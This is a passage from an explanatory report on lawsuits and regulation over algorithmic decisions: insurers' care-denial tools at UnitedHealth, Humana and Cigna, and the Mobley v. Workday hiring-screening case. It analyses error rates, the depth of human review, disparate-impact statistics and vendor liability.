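All four rows are consistent with a 90% reversal rate. The last row is correct only if unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

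The complaint also borrows its 0.2% figure from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, which covered Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare plans. KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage suggest that patients appeal roughly one in ten refusals of advance approval. If they won 90% of those appeals, at least 9% of all refusals would be wrong, which would be a serious problem but a tenth of the size the headline figure suggests.

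A successful appeal does not always mean that the original decision was a mistake. The patient may have sent new records, or the insurer may have given in. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays late-stage claims to avoid scrutiny, which would make some reversals tactical. Even when a denial is wrong, the software may not have caused the error, particularly if a doctor made the decision.

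UnitedHealth denies the 90% allegation and says it appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. The plaintiffs suing Humana also allege "over 90 percent", which supports UnitedHealth's explanation. When UnitedHealth asked the plaintiffs suing it for the basis of their claim, they named STAT's reporting, three former naviHealth employees, the Senate investigation and conversations with more than 150 people who believed the program had affected them. These sources may reveal much about how naviHealth worked, but people who seek a lawyer are not a representative sample of patients.

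Michigan's unemployment agency got more useful evidence by re-examining the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. An insurer could do the same by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials without knowing the forecast or the original decision. A sample of 400 would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

### Humana's parallel case

Patients sued Humana in December 2023 in the federal court for the Western District of Kentucky, alleging that it also used naviHealth's program. They make similar allegations about discipline and repeated denials. In August 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

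Tunheim had held that the contract claims against UnitedHealth arose from denials of benefits, and so needed a waiver of Medicare's appeals requirement. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) instead held that the contract and good-faith claims against Humana did not challenge benefit decisions. The plaintiffs say that they paid premiums for an individual assessment and did not get one, which they can try to prove without showing that any denial was wrong.

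This reasoning could apply to everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including members who never asked for post-acute care. The plaintiffs bring these two claims for all of them, and all would have paid for the promised review, whether or not they ever needed it.

The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can sue Humana as a group. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) requires Humana to respond to the request for a class action by 13 January 2027 and allows the plaintiffs to reply until 13 April.

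### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a case

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the test or treatment on a claim matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. It does not make predictions. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that when there was no match, Cigna's doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

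At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Some claims may have received real attention, but the doctors could have spent two minutes each on at most 3,000 of them, or 1% of the total, even if they spent no time on the rest.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments. It also said the checks take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. But the patient may still have to pay the bill. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If that was correct, and patients with wrong denials appealed no more often than others, appeals could correct at most one wrong denial in 20.

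Whether these denials required medical judgment depends on why the claims were denied. An insurer can send back a claim with the wrong code without medical judgment, but if Cigna rejected a test as medically unnecessary for a particular patient, a doctor needed to know something about that patient.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in the federal court for the Eastern District of California. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. The latest order found was the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 29 April, which only set deadlines. It gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to request a class action and Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request. The court has not decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

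### Rules that require a clinician

California responded with Senate Bill 1120, which has been in force since January 2025 and applies regardless of what an insurer's plan documents promise. It covers health plans and insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

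The software must also base its output on information about the individual patient, not solely on data about a group. A forecast based only on what happened to similar patients would have difficulty meeting this requirement. Insurers must let state regulators inspect the tools and must periodically review their performance.

The law probably does not apply to Medicare Advantage. Under Tunheim's reasoning, federal standards already govern how these plans make coverage decisions, so they preempt state rules on the same subject.

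The federal standards are similar in substance. Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as not medically necessary, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. Under CMS guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use software like nH Predict to help predict how long a patient will stay in post-acute care, but it may not end that care on the basis of the prediction alone.

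None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. A doctor who glances at a file and signs has arguably "reviewed" it, so a regulator or court needs evidence of what the doctor did.

### Evidence that a doctor reviewed the case

Dividing the doctors' working hours by the number of denials gives an upper limit on the average time per case. UnitedHealth's 122 medical directors would work a total of 4,880 hours a week if each worked 40. If they issued 10,000 denials a week, they could spend an average of at most 29 minutes on each, which is plausible for a careful review. At 100,000 a week, the limit would be about three minutes. The true average would be lower in both cases because medical directors also handle cases they approve and work for other insurers. UnitedHealth has agreed to disclose how many notices ending coverage it issued, so the plaintiffs should be able to do this calculation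 with real numbers.

Medical directors who have enough time to review a case may still not judge it independently, so it also matters how often they continue coverage when a coordinator refers a case, and how often they let a stay run past the forecast date. Like any override rate, a low figure is ambiguous on its own, especially if coordinators refer only weak cases. But if coverage ended on the forecast day for patients whose recoveries differed widely, the software probably had more influence than UnitedHealth admits.

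Staff targets are easier to interpret. A written target tied to the forecast, or a warning to a coordinator whose patients stayed too long, would be strong evidence that employees had no authority to depart from the forecast. A lack of such documents would help UnitedHealth, though managers can apply pressure in conversation. The records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose should show which account is more accurate.

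UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023 but kept using it to manage stays already under way. If the forecasts had been causing refusals, the refusal rate for advance approvals should have fallen after that date relative to the rate at which UnitedHealth ended existing stays. This would be another test of the tool's effect, and it would be most reliable for the rest of 2023, because Medicare's stricter rules on coverage decisions took effect in January 2024.

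## Workday's applicant screening: can the supplier be liable?

UnitedHealth owns the company behind nH Predict, so patients can sue one corporate group over both the forecasts and the denials. Job applicants usually deal with an employer that decides whom to hire and a separate vendor whose software sorts the applications. In Mobley v. Workday, filed in February 2023, applicants sued only the vendor. The case is pending before Judge Rita Lin in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

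### What the software does

Employers use Workday's platform to collect and process applications on their own websites. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that in 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting and employers made more than 27 million offers.

The plaintiffs say that Workday's AI scores, sorts, ranks or screens these applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features they challenge. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting and gives the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider.

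Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read it. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this.

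Workday mainly argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. They can turn the AI features on or off, or ignore the results. The company also told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. But software can disadvantage a group without identifying it, by relying on details that correlate with membership. Mobley's résumé, for example, suggests his age and race because it says he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men.

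### Disparate impact

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, but need not prove intent. The employer can still win by justifying the practice. In race and sex cases, it must show that the practice, such as a hiring test, is job-related and necessary for the business. In age cases, it need only show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

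Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 500 older people apply for jobs, and a tool advances 300 of the younger applicants and 100 of the older ones. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so older applicants advance two-thirds as often. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign for race and sex. The guidelines do not cover age, but the same ratio can be calculated for it. With this many applicants, the gap is about four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

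An employer that advanced three of ten younger applicants and one of five older ones would also have rates of 30% and 20%. But if it had advanced one more older applicant, the older group would have had the higher rate, 40%. A small employer therefore cannot learn much about a tool from its own vacancies.

### A recruiter who sees only the top of the list

Suppose another vacancy attracts 400 applicants, of whom 30 are well suited to the job. Software ranks everyone, and the recruiter reads only the first 40 applications.

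| Well-suited applicants | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 15 |
| Ranked in the top 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Chosen for interview by a perfect recruiter | 12 | 6 |
| Never seen | 3 | 9 |

This recruiter makes no mistakes and ignores age, yet well-suited older applicants reach an interview half as often as well-suited younger ones. The recruiter rejects the 22 unsuitable people in the top 40, an override rate of 55%, which looks like vigilant review. But *d*, the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, is zero for errors below the cut-off, however good the reviewer is.

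Reading a few lower-ranked applications would reveal the problem but do little to fix it. If the recruiter also read 20 of the other 360 at random, they would find a well-suited person in only about half of such vacancies. Over 50 similar vacancies, the extra 1,000 applications would include about 33 well-suited people, 25 of them aged 40 or over. That would be enough to show that the ranking was placing good applicants too low, and which age group most of them came from.

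Whether Workday's customers work like this is a question of fact for each employer. Workday says its software cannot reject anyone without some employer involvement, and a recruiter can still open an application that receives a "low" score.

### Choosing candidates with biased recommendations

Recruiters who read every application can still be swayed by a biased tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an online experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and used names and group memberships to suggest that a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They also simulated the AI's recommendations to control which group it favoured and how strongly.

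People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job.

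The 90% figure probably overstates how often a recruiter would accept a clearly worse candidate, because the résumés were equally good and participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice. But recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates, and a consistent bias in choosing between them is enough to produce a disparate impact. The European experiments with 1,400 professionals, described in the first section, also found that people were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

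### When a vendor counts as an employer's agent

The federal laws that Mobley relies on apply to employers, and Workday argued that a software vendor is not one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (12 July 2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor could be one. Each law defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held agents liable when employers delegated traditional functions such as hiring to them.

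Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. Judge Lin had to assume that his factual allegations were true, and she found the claim plausible because Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" and some of the rejection emails had arrived in the middle of the night.

Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. In an earlier case, an appeals court had held an outside administrator liable as the employer's agent for calculating pensions from mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

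Under her ruling, a vendor is an employer's agent only if its tool helps decide whom to hire. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email service that delivers the rejections.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley, arguing that a vendor may be an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. The EEOC also argued that Workday was an employment agency, according to HR Reporter's *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook*. Lin rejected the employment agency theory because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and had not alleged facts showing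 that Workday recruited candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is not the same as intending that result.

Lin accepted more than 100 rejections as grounds for suspicion, but they are weak evidence of what the software did. By the plaintiffs' figures, about 7.6% of applications in 2024 led to an offer. An applicant with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 probability of being rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance of an offer were 2%, that probability would be 13%. Applicants differ widely in how strong they are and which jobs they apply for, so a long run of rejections needs supporting statistics about other applicants.

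### The age-discrimination collective

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley's age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which Lin issued on 16 May, allowed them to notify others and invite them to join a *collective action*. A collective action includes only people who opt in, while a class action usually includes everyone who does not opt out.

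The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday replied that nobody met the definition because it does not recommend applicants. Lin disagreed because a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denied recommendation. She left open whether any score below "strong" would also count. She held that software can take part in a decision even if a person has to complete it.

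Workday also objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used different settings. Lin answered that the central question, whether the AI system disadvantages older people, was the same for every member of the collective. Applicants asking the court to stop a discriminatory practice do not have to prove that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury. Their qualifications could still affect any damages.

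This decision was preliminary, made before the evidence was complete and under a low standard of proof. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, and that the invitation could reach hundreds of millions of people. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, and more than 15,000 did.

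### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view. Their decisions do not bind Lin, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit, and on 6 March 2026 she ruled that applicants can bring such claims.

In the same ruling, she dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed them to amend both. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing sees little change in the case as a result. The disability claim had failed because the plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, had not explained how software could detect either condition from a job application. In the amended version, the plaintiffs alleged that software could infer poor health from medical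 leave or gaps in employment.

On 22 June, Lin let both amended claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Lin rejected this, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own regulated activities. She removed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because she had not given permission to add either.

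Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July that Lin had refused to let Workday take the age question straight to the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the Seventh and Eleventh, the federal age claim, on which the whole collective depends, will fail. The race, sex and disability claims rest on other laws.

The federal government has stopped supporting this kind of claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC guidance cited in support of Mobley is no longer on the agency's website. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to gather the evidence themselves.

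### The evidence so far

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined.

Applicants do not see their scores, so they could hardly know this. In 2025, Workday confirmed that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented, so the records could show this for at least one of the three features.

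Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, that is a serious gap in an age-discrimination case. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for missing ages.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less persuasive, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful comparison would test whether the gap between older and younger applicants' selection rates was wider at the 112 employers than at the others, or grew after the 112 turned the feature on. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

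### Who should answer for a biased tool

Vendors control the design of screening tools, so they may know about discrimination that employers do not. Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical tool that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, where the vendor knows this but the employers who buy it do not. The lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

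Vendors can also measure errors more easily than employers can. A small employer cannot detect a disparity from 15 applicants, whereas Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. One correction by the vendor could improve decisions at all of them. However, the vendor may be able to withhold its findings from the people affected. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

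One argument against supplier liability is that employers write the job posting, choose the settings and decide how much weight to give a score. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It adds that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, so a disparity at one employer may not be evidence of a disparity at another. If a recruiter ignores the scores and prefers younger people, making Workday pay would punish the wrong company and leave the cause in place.

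That argument is a good reason to require proof of causation, but not to exempt vendors altogether. A vendor whose product only applies the employer's own rule is already protected under Lin's spreadsheet example. The case for liability is strongest where the vendor chose how the software weighs a résumé and the employer cannot see or change that weighting. MiDAS's vendors also said their customer had decided everything, and they could at least point out that the agency had written the logic trees.

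Lin has held that a vendor can be an agent, but no jury or appeals court has considered whether Workday was one. European applicants could not bring such a claim under the new Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover discrimination.

### What employers remain liable for

Holding a vendor liable as an agent does not release the employer. Lin wrote that employers cannot avoid liability for discrimination by delegating hiring. Disparate impact requires no intent, so an employer can be liable for a tool's bias even if it did not know about the bias and had no way to check for it. The employer may be able to obtain reimbursement from the vendor, but only if their contract or another legal rule allows it.

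Bussing advises employers to monitor their hiring outcomes by protected group. The figures need to cover everyone who applied, including people whose applications nobody opened. In the ranked-list example, every well-suited applicant whom the recruiter saw got an interview, regardless of age, so an employer that audited only those decisions would find no bias.
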